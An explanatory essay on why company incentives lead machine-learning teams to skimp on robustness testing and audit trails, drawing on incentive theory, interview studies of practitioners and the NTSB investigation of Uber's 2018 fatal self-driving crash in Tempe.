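# How company incentives shape the testing and auditability of machine-learning products

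## Why testing and record-keeping lose out to features

Machine learning is a way of making software whose behaviour comes mostly from data and only partly from rules that a programmer writes. Banks use it to score loan applications, carmakers use it to steer vehicles, and technology companies use it to rank posts and run chatbots. Before releasing such a product, a company has to decide how long to test it, which bad results would stop the launch, and what records to keep so that someone could later work out what the system did. This work competes with new features for engineers and time, and it is easy to drop when time runs short. The reasons are mostly ordinary economic ones, and economists and management researchers had worked out several of them long before companies released chatbots.

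### From data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes six stages in developing a general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot. Developers collect and clean data, then train a base model on it, which takes weeks or months for the largest models. They refine the base model for its intended use, alternating between training and testing until the results meet their specification. Then they combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, filters for harmful requests, and web access. They release the whole system and continue to monitor and update it. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A fraud detector goes through roughly the same stages on a far smaller budget.

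An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. The most common kind scores the model on examples that its builders kept out of the training data. Robustness testing checks whether the system still behaves acceptably on unusual, changed or hostile inputs. A tester might rephrase a request, cut the connection to a database halfway through a task, or test a car's camera on a road in heavy rain. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm, so that the company finds the faults before release.

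*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical order for the last steps in releasing a new version of a safety-critical control system. Engineers score the new version on held-out scenarios and stress it in a simulator. They run it in shadow mode, where it logs what it would have done while the old version still does the work. They then give it to a small share of users (a canary release), and release it to everyone only once they have tested the monitoring and the rollback (the return to the previous version). Many companies also run an A/B test at this point, giving some users the new version and others the old one, and comparing their behaviour. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a list of practices from the travel site Booking.com, tells teams to run an A/B test for every model change. Companies often compare an engagement metric, a measure of how much or how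 often people use the product, such as the number of daily active users.

A release gate is a check that a product must pass before launch, run by someone with the power to stop the launch. An evaluation is blocking if failing it stops the release, and tracked if the result is only recorded and the launch goes ahead either way. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, describes a gate as a decision to accept or reject a version based on a limited sample. A gate is sound at the 5% level, for instance, if it lets an unacceptable version through at most 5% of the time. A pass therefore gives only limited confidence, and a team that halves the sample has weaker evidence for the same entry on the launch checklist. Alenezi adds that a version that passed at launch can later become unacceptable with no change to the software, because its inputs have drifted away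 from the data used to develop it, so someone has to keep paying for testing after launch.

### What it takes to reconstruct one decision

An audit trail is the set of records that lets someone reconstruct what a system did, which version did it, and who approved it. Auditability is how well someone outside the team could check claims about a system using its records and access to it.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe an invented case. A bank buys a language model, trains it further on old customer-service transcripts, and puts it on its website to answer mortgage questions. Months later, a loan officer passes on a complaint that a customer followed the assistant's advice, but the underwriters then found the recommended mortgage unsuitable for that customer's income. An investigator would want six things.

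| Record | What it settles in the mortgage case |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which release, with which prompts and settings, was answering customers on that channel that day |
| Data version | Which transcripts and policies shaped the model, and which interest rates it was looking up |
| Input | What the customer asked and what they disclosed about their income |
| Output | What the assistant recommended, word for word |
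| Test results | Whether anyone had tried it on customers like this one, and which limits the bank knew of at sign-off |
| Approver | Who allowed the release, for which customers, and which checks they waived |

According to Alenezi, the behaviour of a machine-learning system depends jointly on its code, data, model, prompts and computing environment, so anyone who wants to reproduce a past result needs the same version of each. The records of these versions have to refer to the same moment, and few can be filled in afterwards. If nobody stored the prompt that was live in March, an investigator in June has to rely on memory.

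In many companies, according to Ojewale and colleagues, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Some developers publish a system card (also called a model card), a report on a model's tests, risks and limits. But a system card describes the product at one release, so the bank could not use it to find out what was running on a given afternoon.

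Getting people to keep a proper audit trail is probably harder than building the software for one. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library, as a proof of concept, that attaches to an existing training script in a few lines and links every entry to the one before it, so that later alterations show. They list scale among the unsolved problems and warn that a trail gives the order of events without proving that one caused another. Even with such a tool, somebody has to write down why they approved a release or waived a test, when they would rather be releasing the product. Some companies may also prefer thin records, because a full record is as useful to a plaintiff as it is to an engineer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information about training data, such as protecting trade secrets, but notes that withholding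 it can also conceal the use of unlicensed material.

### Why this work is easy to cut

Robustness tests are useful because they prevent failures, but nobody can point to a failure that didn't happen, so the benefit is harder to see than a delayed launch.

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes the capability trap, a pattern found in more than a dozen case studies of firms trying to improve how they worked. The studies were made over a decade, in industries from semiconductors to oil. When a team under pressure skips maintenance, training or documentation, its output rises at once because those hours go into production. The damage appears months later, when the team is further behind and so skips even more of this work.

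The trap is hard for managers to see. In one illustration, a manager wants six more hours of productive work a week from each employee. The employees find two hours by cutting breaks and four by dropping improvement work. The manager attributes all six hours to firmness, and so overestimates the effect of pressure by a factor of three. Promotions make the problem worse because firms tend to reward people who rescue late projects over those whose projects never needed rescuing. The evidence comes from case studies, mostly of manufacturing and product development, which explain how the trap works but don't measure how common it is among machine-learning teams. One example does involve a software engineer, who skips documentation to finish on time and faces the consequences only when she returns to fix bugs. The same pressure could easily leave a machine-learning product without an audit trail.

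Machine learning adds another difficulty because a model can do very well on average and still fail badly on rare inputs. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) are benign and a few are catastrophic. Average accuracy counts them all equally. Suppose a serious failure occurs once in 10,000 uses. A test of 1,000 typical cases will miss it about nine times in ten, but a product with a million uses a day will produce it about a hundred times a day. Testers would need about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once before launch, and that work would change the headline score by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

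In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between average success and reliability by running 15 models on two benchmarks and scoring each on twelve measures. For robustness, they divided a model's accuracy under altered conditions, such as rephrased instructions or failing tools, by its accuracy under normal ones. They left out deliberate attacks, so their measure is narrower than robustness as defined above. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose clearly but reliability rose only a little. They kept the severity of failures out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. For comparison, they cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A company would have to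 test a chatbot for a very long time to gather evidence of that quality.

### Paying for one task out of two

If a company tries to fix this by rewarding good work more strongly, the rewards can backfire. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why, using examples that include a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and teach what the exam covered instead, and the paper's model gives the conditions under which this would happen.

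A simple version goes as follows. A team spends f hours a week on features and t hours on testing and records. It earns a fixed wage, plus a bonus of a for each hour's worth of features and b for each hour's worth of testing. Working has a personal cost C that depends only on the total number of hours. The team chooses f and t to make this as large as possible:

a·f + b·t − C(f + t)

An extra hour of work is equally tiring whether the team spends it on features or testing, so the team will split its time only if both uses add the same amount to its bonus. If the company can count features but cannot measure how good the testing was, it has nothing to base a testing bonus on. Any bonus for features, however small, will then lead the team to spend every hour on features.

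As a hypothetical example, suppose a team will willingly work 40 hours for its wage, and each hour beyond that adds one more unit of strain than the hour before. With no bonus, the team works 40 hours and does not mind how it divides them, so the company can ask for 30 hours of features and 10 of testing. With a bonus of 5 units per hour of feature work, the team works 45 hours and spends them all on features, so the company gets five more hours of work in total but loses all 10 hours of testing.

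Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job is worth nothing unless an unmeasured task is done, the best contract is a flat wage, even for a worker who does not mind risk.

Real engineers are not so fluid, of course, and many test carefully out of professional pride. The general version of the model allows for that. Let k be the number of testing hours that each extra hour of features displaces. The best bonus for features is then proportional to

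(value of one more feature hour) − k × (value of one more testing hour)

and it shrinks further if the measure of features is noisy and the team dislikes risk. If testing is valuable and easily displaced, the right bonus can be zero or even negative. If k is below zero, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier, the conclusion reverses and a feature bonus helps both. That case is not far-fetched in software, where a good set of automated tests lets engineers change code faster. The model bites hardest on work that does not speed up the next feature, which describes a search for rare failures, or a log that only an outside investigator will ever read.

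Several remedies follow from this analysis. The company can weaken the rewards for features, including promotion and praise as well as money. It can also put the two tasks in separate jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the hardest-to-measure tasks should go to one person on weak incentives and the easiest-to-measure to another on strong ones. Independent validation, in which a model is tested by people who did not build it and do not gain from its release, separates the jobs in this way. The company can get better at measuring the neglected task, which makes it safer to reward work on features. Where rewards fail, it can use rules such as a release gate, since in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model restricting what people may do is a substitute for rewarding them for doing the right thing.

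Each of these remedies has limits. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that some tasks cannot be separated, because a worker can always trade care for speed within a single job. An outside validator can find that a model is fragile, but the builders chose the training data that made it fragile. A company that starts counting tests measures their number but not their quality, so the original problem recurs within testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from sales forces and fast-food franchises. It fits the direction of the effect their model predicts but doesn't show how large the effect is in a software company.

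### A hypothetical week's delay

Even a team whose testing everyone can measure may ship too early if it does not bear the losses. Suppose a hypothetical company could spend one more week on robustness tests, at a cost of $2 million in delay. The tests would cut the chance of a $100 million failure from 6% to 3%. On average, the company would avoid $3 million in losses, which is more than the delay would cost, so it should wait.

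The team that makes the decision faces different costs. Suppose it bears the whole cost of a delay, because its standing depends on meeting a promised date, but only a tenth of the loss from a failure, which would fall mostly on shareholders and other departments. It compares a 0.3 million loss from failure with a 2 million cost of delay, and ships.

The problem is the mismatch between the team's shares, a tenth of the loss and all of the delay, rather than the small share itself. A team that bore a tenth of each would weigh 0.3 million in expected losses avoided against 0.2 million in delay costs and would wait, as the company wants. A team that bears the whole delay would have to bear more than two thirds of the loss before waiting became worthwhile. Experience will not correct the team's choice quickly either, since 94 launches in 100 go well without the extra week and 97 go well with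 it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or when they fall on third parties. Suppose the same product failure would also do 100 million dollars of damage to people whom the company will never have to compensate, and that a second week of testing, at the same price, would halve the risk again, from 3% to 1.5%. The second week would cost the company 2 million dollars and save it an expected 1.5 million, but the expected saving for everyone, including the company, would be 3 million. Even a company with perfect internal incentives would therefore release a week too soon. A better bonus scheme cannot fix this, but legal liability or a requirement for regulatory approval before release might, because either could make the company take the harm to others into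 account.

### The case for releasing early

The example leaves out the harm that delay often does to customers. While they wait for a better fraud detector, they remain exposed to fraud it could have caught, and the version already in use has faults of its own. The company also risks losing customers to a rival that tests less.

A stronger argument is that some faults appear only in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. It cites a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models did, so more weeks of testing with the same benchmarks would not have exposed the difference.

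Companies respond to this by treating the release itself as part of the testing. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of machine-learning engineers, engineers at several organisations described releasing a new model in one to four stages, each to a larger audience. An engineer at a large company said the purpose was to catch problems before they reached customers. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) found that engineers used shadow mode to weed out ideas that would have failed, though one warned that the early stages do not give a good sample of how a model will behave in production.

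Releasing a new version to a small share of users first can have large advantages. Suppose again that a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, in a product with a million uses a day. If the company gives the new version to 1% of users for two days, they will use it 20,000 times, and the company has an 86% chance of seeing the failure, against about 10% with the test of 1,000 cases. If losses grow in proportion to the number of people exposed, a failure that would have cost 100 million dollars at full launch costs about 1 million at this stage. The full launch slips by two days instead of a week.

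Releasing a new version to a small share of users first works only under demanding conditions. Someone has to notice the failure, which is hard if the dashboard shows engagement and the harm does not reduce it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that research on canary releases mostly concerns ordinary software, judged on engagement or system metrics, and that little formal work covers models whose data keep shifting. When the inputs change during the trial, the company cannot easily tell whether the new version caused the results. The harm also has to be small and reversible. A company can withdraw a bad search ranking within minutes, but it cannot undo a car crash or recall a model whose weights the public has downloaded. The first 1% of users also bear the risk for everyone else, often without knowing it.

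Quick rollback also needs records. To return to the last good version, a team has to know which version that was, what data and settings it used, and when the trouble began. The bank's investigator was looking for largely the same entries, so a company that has skimped on its audit trail is also poorly equipped to release early and repair the damage fast.

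## What studies of machine-learning teams have found

Economic theory gives reasons to expect companies to skimp on testing and records, but it cannot show how often they do. Since about 2019, researchers have been asking the people who build machine-learning products about their work. Most of this research concerns responsible AI, the industry's term for work on fairness, explainability, privacy, safety and accountability. Responsible AI overlaps only partly with robustness testing and audit trails. For example, a team can check that its loan model treats men and women alike without ever testing the model on unusual inputs. But both kinds of work compete with product features, so how companies treat one gives some indication of how they treat the other.

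### A review of 161 studies

The fullest summary is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It includes only peer-reviewed papers that studied industry practitioners directly, so it leaves out papers that only proposed a tool. Deng, Balayn and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew and ran keyword searches in four computer-science databases. They also searched the databases of other disciplines, where they read only the first 300 results for each query. They then followed citations in both directions until they found no new relevant papers.

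Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the 161 papers, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 papers and workshops in 26, often alongside interviews. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while watching them work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

More than 120 of the papers, from the earliest to the latest, reported that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Each paper counts once, whether one interviewee raised the problem or all of them did. The count is good evidence that people who do this work widely feel neglected, but much weaker evidence of how much the low priority reduces testing.

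### How a check gets squeezed

According to Deng and colleagues, the people who run the checks often have to work within schedules and budgets set by model developers or feature teams. In interviews for studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said that short deadlines had limited them to surface-level tests for bias when they could have done deeper ones. Leaders often push back when a check would cost money or delay a launch. Companies assign engineers to core model development first, which leaves few for testing. Those few often take on work outside their formal roles and burn out. Some of their colleagues see this and choose better-resourced work, which presumably makes the shortage worse.

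For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies, mostly large multinationals. The interviewees said that companies rewarded product teams for launching products and features, and research teams for publishing papers. One research scientist said that a product team would call a proposed fix nice but unrelated to how the company measured the team's performance.

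Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews. Where a review was voluntary, only some teams used it, and the people who found a problem did not always have the power to act on it, so even a thorough review was not a release gate. Time pressure also affected the quality of the tests. One research manager described having a month to build a dataset for adversarial testing, which uses inputs chosen to make a product fail. The team had to think of all the keywords that might cause trouble, so the dataset could cover only the failures they imagined.

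Rismani and colleagues also asked whether two methods from safety engineering, both used by aerospace and nuclear engineers, would help. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail, score each failure for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. In system theoretic process analysis, they map who or what controls each part of the system and look for control actions that would be dangerous if taken wrongly, too late or not at all. The interviewees thought the methods could give their work more structure but expected trouble fitting them into such a fast-moving industry. These were first impressions, since the interviewees had about five minutes of introduction to each method and ten minutes to discuss it.

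*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews from late 2019 with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations, which already showed the conflict with product goals. Eleven did responsible-AI work voluntarily, outside their official jobs, and some of these volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. Companies mostly measured the practitioners on work that brought in revenue, and those in product teams often had to express their results in clicks, new users or customers lost. Under time pressure, people turned to short-term goals that were easy to measure, much as the multitask model predicts.

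Most of these organisations acted in response to bad publicity or the threat of it. Some practitioners learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out. Rakova and colleagues later presented their early findings to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. Several groups there recommended giving people at many levels of a company a veto over AI systems that no other consideration could override, which is a much stronger check than most release gates.

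Companies may still produce records, but in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, documentation had become just a compliance task, and practitioners feared that their own processes were becoming box-ticking. This may be worse for an outside investigator than a missing record, because the investigator may take a completed form as a sign that somebody did the check properly.

### What smaller companies cannot afford

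Start-ups seem to have more trouble than large technology companies. They have less money, rarely have a dedicated team, and may not survive a slow year. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) draws on interviews with 17 people. Most worked at start-ups, and the rest worked at a few larger companies outside the technology giants, a city government and an investment firm.

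For these companies, testing takes computing power as well as staff time. Training the same model several times on the same data can produce models with different defects, so well-funded teams can train several, compare them and release the best. Only one interviewee, at the most technology-focused company in the sample, described doing this. A pet-care start-up whose data was mostly dog videos could afford to train only one. Each time it retrained the model on a larger collection of videos, performance dropped unpredictably. The company therefore updated the model rarely and added more varied data only when users' needs required it. That kept the trial version of its product stable, but Hopkins and Booth warn that in a released product the same caution can prolong a model's biases.

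Interviewees described teams using accuracy figures to satisfy investors. This may lead a team to delay collecting the varied data that would make its model more robust.

Only four companies in the sample versioned their models extensively. The pet-care start-up saved every model and dataset, but could pay for the storage only because Google had given it cloud credits. Someone at a language-learning start-up said it was too early for the company to invest in versioning. A consulting firm tracked large changes to its data and models through informal discussions.

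According to Hopkins and Booth, individual staff at smaller organisations generally have more power over decisions than staff at large ones. Some teams at these smaller organisations wanted better records but could not pay for them. Cheaper storage would probably improve such a company's audit trail more than changing how it rewards its engineers would.

### When a bad score gives no one anything to fix

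Testing machine learning is held back by technical difficulty as well as by low pay-offs and tight budgets. Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, combined 50 interview and survey studies covering more than 4,758 practitioners, though some people may have taken part in more than one study. The studies were about engineering more than ethics, so they bear more directly on robustness testing. Practitioners considered it important to test and monitor models in production, but found it difficult and often did not do it. Many also saw data versioning as unattainable. The causes the paper lists include a lack of organisational incentives and the absence of a specification. For example, a team with a model that summarises documents has to decide what a good summary is before testing it, whereas a programmer can test a payroll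 system against the tax rules.

Language models have made testing harder. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. The practitioners were building products on language models, mostly ones that other companies had trained. The products included a system for writing up clinical conversations, a legal research tool and voice assistants for cars. Twelve practitioners began with what they called vibe checks, in which they tried the product informally and judged whether the answers felt right. Only six described documenting their evaluation methods for later use. One participant, who worked on governance at a large company, reported that some teams launched without evaluating their products at all.

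Teams that did evaluate their products often could not use the results, a problem van der Maden and colleagues found in 17 of their 19 interviews. A chatbot's bad score may come from the prompt, the underlying model, the search that supplies it with documents, or the setting that controls how random its answers are. The same governance specialist's team had agreed to score whether answers were grounded in the customer's own documents. When she asked what the developers would do if the score came out at 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. Nobody would tell her whether a bad enough score would make them withdraw the product. Because no one would name a failing score, this became a tracked evaluation rather than a blocking one, without anyone having decided that it should.

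Another participant said that when findings arrived late in development, the team's response was "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later", and afterwards nobody invested in fixing the known faults. A designer of voice systems for vehicles said that early in a project, user tests mattered only so far as they helped win internal funding.

It is hard to tell from these accounts how much of the problem is motive. A manager who launches despite a score of 4.6 out of ten may be careless, or may not know what the team could fix with another week. The two causes probably reinforce each other. One data scientist in the study used system theoretic process analysis to tie every test to a specific requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had missed. Setting this up takes work before it produces results, and a team credited only for launches has little reason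 to do it.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models, and that companies should support them rather than replace them. This seems right for exploring what a new model can do, but a vibe check is almost no use to an outsider as evidence unless someone records it. One designer kept such a record when she tested a creative-writing assistant. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, judged whether each reply sounded like that character, and entered a mark in a large spreadsheet. Her marks were subjective, but another person could see what she had tried and dispute them.

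Better-funded teams have this difficulty too. Van der Maden and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of teams at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. It found that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and that manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort.

There is much less evidence about AI agents. The products in the 2025 interviews mostly answered questions, held conversations or summarised text, and participants described documentation on how to evaluate a product, not logs of what it did for each user. An agent may take dozens of steps before it fails, which makes a fault harder to trace and a good log more valuable. Deng and colleagues consider even generative AI, the broader class that includes chatbots, substantially under-studied. They call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which may differ from older technology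 companies in pace and stakes.

### What improved after 2023

In the early studies, developers typically tested for unfairness after a public incident or because one colleague insisted. In studies published since 2023, Deng and colleagues found that many practitioners had established in-house procedures, some had dedicated testing pipelines, and some developers tested out of habit. Companies had created posts such as responsible-AI engineer and ethics specialist. Some teams had started collecting users' reports of failures in internal databases, which are closer to an audit trail than a fairness score is.

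Deng and colleagues report that some companies had also made high-quality documentation for continuous model evaluation a key performance indicator for some practitioners, meaning one of the measures used to appraise them. They think this kept people doing a laborious task that earlier studies had found companies rarely rewarded. It is the review's most direct example of a company changing the incentive to keep records, but the evidence for it is thin. The review cites two studies, one about involving domain experts in generating data and one about how people learn responsible AI on the job. Judging by their subjects, neither was designed to test whether appraising staff on documentation improved the records.

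Such a target, like a count of tests, rewards volume unless a reviewer reads the documents and judges whether someone unfamiliar with the work could use them, and the reviewer needs time for this too.

The trend may be smaller than it looks. Once companies have specialists, researchers can interview them, and specialists will naturally describe more routine testing than the developers who answered questions in 2019. One study in the review avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. A change of sample can't explain that result, but it is evidence about attitudes, and a company can take a subject more seriously without testing more. Practitioners in the 2024 and 2025 studies still reported large gaps in staffing between responsible-AI work and core development.

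### Arguments that win resources

Practitioners have had to become good at persuading managers. Deng and colleagues identified four considerations that practitioners thought could win support from their teams or leaders.

One way to encourage testing and auditability is to reduce the effort they require. A test that runs inside the tools engineers already use, and explains what its result means, takes less of their time than a separate review. Another is to appeal to long-term profit, since fewer failures mean lower legal costs and a better reputation. Customer demand is a more immediate incentive, because a buyer who asks for an explainable model is offering a sale now. Practitioners also cite regulation, including laws not yet in force, which gives them a reason that does not depend on anyone's personal ethics.

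Many practitioners had used the profit argument, but several of the studies caution against relying on it. They describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only when these suited the business. Practitioners said the argument tended to produce superficial compliance. It also gives a company no reason to prevent harm to people who will never sue or stop buying. Customer demand can also fail to protect people affected by a product. A bank may insist that its supplier's credit model be accurate, but the applicants the bank turns down are not the supplier's customers.

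Reducing the effort a test takes looks like the safest of the four, since it helps no matter what the manager cares about. It won't help, though, when the test's main drawback is that it might stop a launch. Regulation can help in that case, though its effect seems to vary with a company's resources. At one well-resourced listed company, Hopkins and Booth heard that complying with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, had taken more than six months of engineering time and had greatly improved the company's handling of data. Most of their other interviewees said the law had not substantially changed their work.

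These are reports of what people found persuasive. None of them shows how much more testing a company did after hearing the argument.

### How far to trust the interviews

The most obvious weakness of these studies is that most participants were engineers, designers or responsible-AI specialists, and people in almost any department will say that it needs more staff. Deng and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to product managers, executives, lawyers and procurement staff, whose decisions also shape the outcome. A product manager might reply that the skipped check was slow, vague and unlikely to find anything. Sometimes that would be true, but interviews cannot establish when, because nobody knows what the skipped check would have found.

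On the other hand, people with the worst stories may have kept them to themselves. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews, and several participants asked to check the written notes to protect their anonymity. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality limited what some of their participants could disclose.

The samples are also heavily Western. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia, though China has many of the world's leading AI developers. The share of papers with US participants is unclear, because Deng and colleagues give it as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. They also report that every interview study had between 12 and 55 participants, which makes their standard deviation of 25.79 impossible. These errors do not affect the main findings, but they are a reason not to rely on the review's minor statistics.

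Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published papers that met the review's criteria, so they were partly summarising their own field's argument for its value. But the finding that technology companies underfund this work is unflattering to Microsoft, and it agrees with what researchers elsewhere have reported.

The interview studies are fairly convincing evidence that companies reward launches and that teams cut back on checks, but much less convincing evidence that the first causes the second. An engineer knows whether her appraisal mentions testing and whether her team launched with a known fault, but she is much less able to judge whether a different appraisal would have changed the launch. Shortages of time, skill and usable test results could produce the same complaints.

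### An experiment that could separate the causes

A large company could find out by varying the incentives among its own teams. It could tell a randomly chosen half of them that their next appraisal would give real weight to testing and records. Separately, it could choose half of all the teams to get a week of testing before each launch that no product manager could take away. A quarter of the teams would then have both, a quarter neither, and half only one.

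| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Appraisal credit helps without the extra week | Staff could already do the work but had too little reason to |
| The extra week helps without appraisal credit | Staff were willing but the schedule left no room |
| Teams improve only with both | Staff need a reason and the hours |
| Neither helps | Staff lack the skills or tools, or cannot act on what they find |

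A team would inflate its own reports and its counts of tests and documents to earn the credit, so the company could not use these to judge the results. To measure testing, researchers could plant known faults in each product before launch, count how many the team found, and remove the rest. To check the records, an outside auditor could pick one of the product's past decisions at random and try to reconstruct it from the team's audit trail.

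Suppose the auditor would succeed with 30% of ordinary teams and 50% of teams with appraisal credit. If the auditor examined one decision per team, the company would need about 90 teams with the credit and 90 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The company could use the same 180 teams to test the protected week. Testing whether the two measures reinforce each other would require about four times as many teams, unless the auditor examined several decisions per team.

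Serious failures after launch are the most important outcome, but they are too rare for a trial of this size to measure. The company would also have to track what it gave up, such as delayed launches and features it never built. A rise in the number of planted faults found would show that appraisals affect testing, but not that the extra testing was worth the delay.

Such a trial would have practical problems because teams talk to each other, and a manager who knows it ends in six months may wait it out. Still, companies that run A/B tests on their users already know how to compare randomly chosen groups. It may be harder to find executives willing to learn that their own appraisal system had been weakening product tests.

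## Uber's self-driving test programme and the 2018 Tempe death

A crash investigation can sometimes show what a skipped test would have found, which interviews cannot do. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport crashes.

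Investigators used the car's logs to reconstruct the last ten seconds before the crash in detail. Uber supplied the data and a playback of the sensor recordings. Crash data is not always so easy to get, as the later dispute over Tesla's records shows.

### From detection to impact

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted where the object would go. It based this prediction on the usual goal of that class, such as driving along a lane, and on the object's earlier positions.

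Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
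|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency begins |

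For about four seconds, the software placed Herzberg outside the car's path while she was walking into it. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or applying the brakes more abruptly than a second limit allowed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the limits could not prevent a crash when the delay ended, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

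Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. That was a reasonable concern. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber had recorded in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

The delay probably mattered less than the failure to predict her path. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at once, within its existing limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Under those limits, the braking force took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low twenties.

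The Volvo came with its own pedestrian detection and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

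### Which faults a test could have exposed

The software's lack of provision for jaywalkers was the easiest fault to find. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on test drives. Engineers could have tested the software by sending the same dummies across a track in front of a self-driving car. After the crash, the British organisation Thatcham Research ran this kind of test on a standard Volvo, using a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided it or slowed significantly.

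A contributor to the System Safety mailing list argued in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* that engineers would have caught the faulty object classes even earlier if they had made a proper list of hazards.

A single track test might have missed the lost tracking history. In good light, the software might have classified a dummy as a pedestrian all the way across, and the car would have passed. To expose the fault, testers would have had to vary the lighting, the clothing and whatever the person was pushing. A cheaper test, which needs no track, is to replay a recorded drive, change one object's class halfway through, and check that its predicted path does not jump. This test would have exposed the fault even if nobody had thought about jaywalkers.

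Uber's engineers knew about the one-second delay because they had designed it. A test could have shown them its effect when the system detected a hazard late, Volvo's automatic braking was disabled and the operator did nothing. A test that assumed an alert operator would have made the same design look safe.

Uber's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but repeating a route is a slow way to discover how a car handles a rare event. After the crash, an internal audit recommended that Uber "consistently require" software to pass track and offline tests before road testing, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. This suggests that Uber had run such tests but had not always made passing them a condition of road testing.

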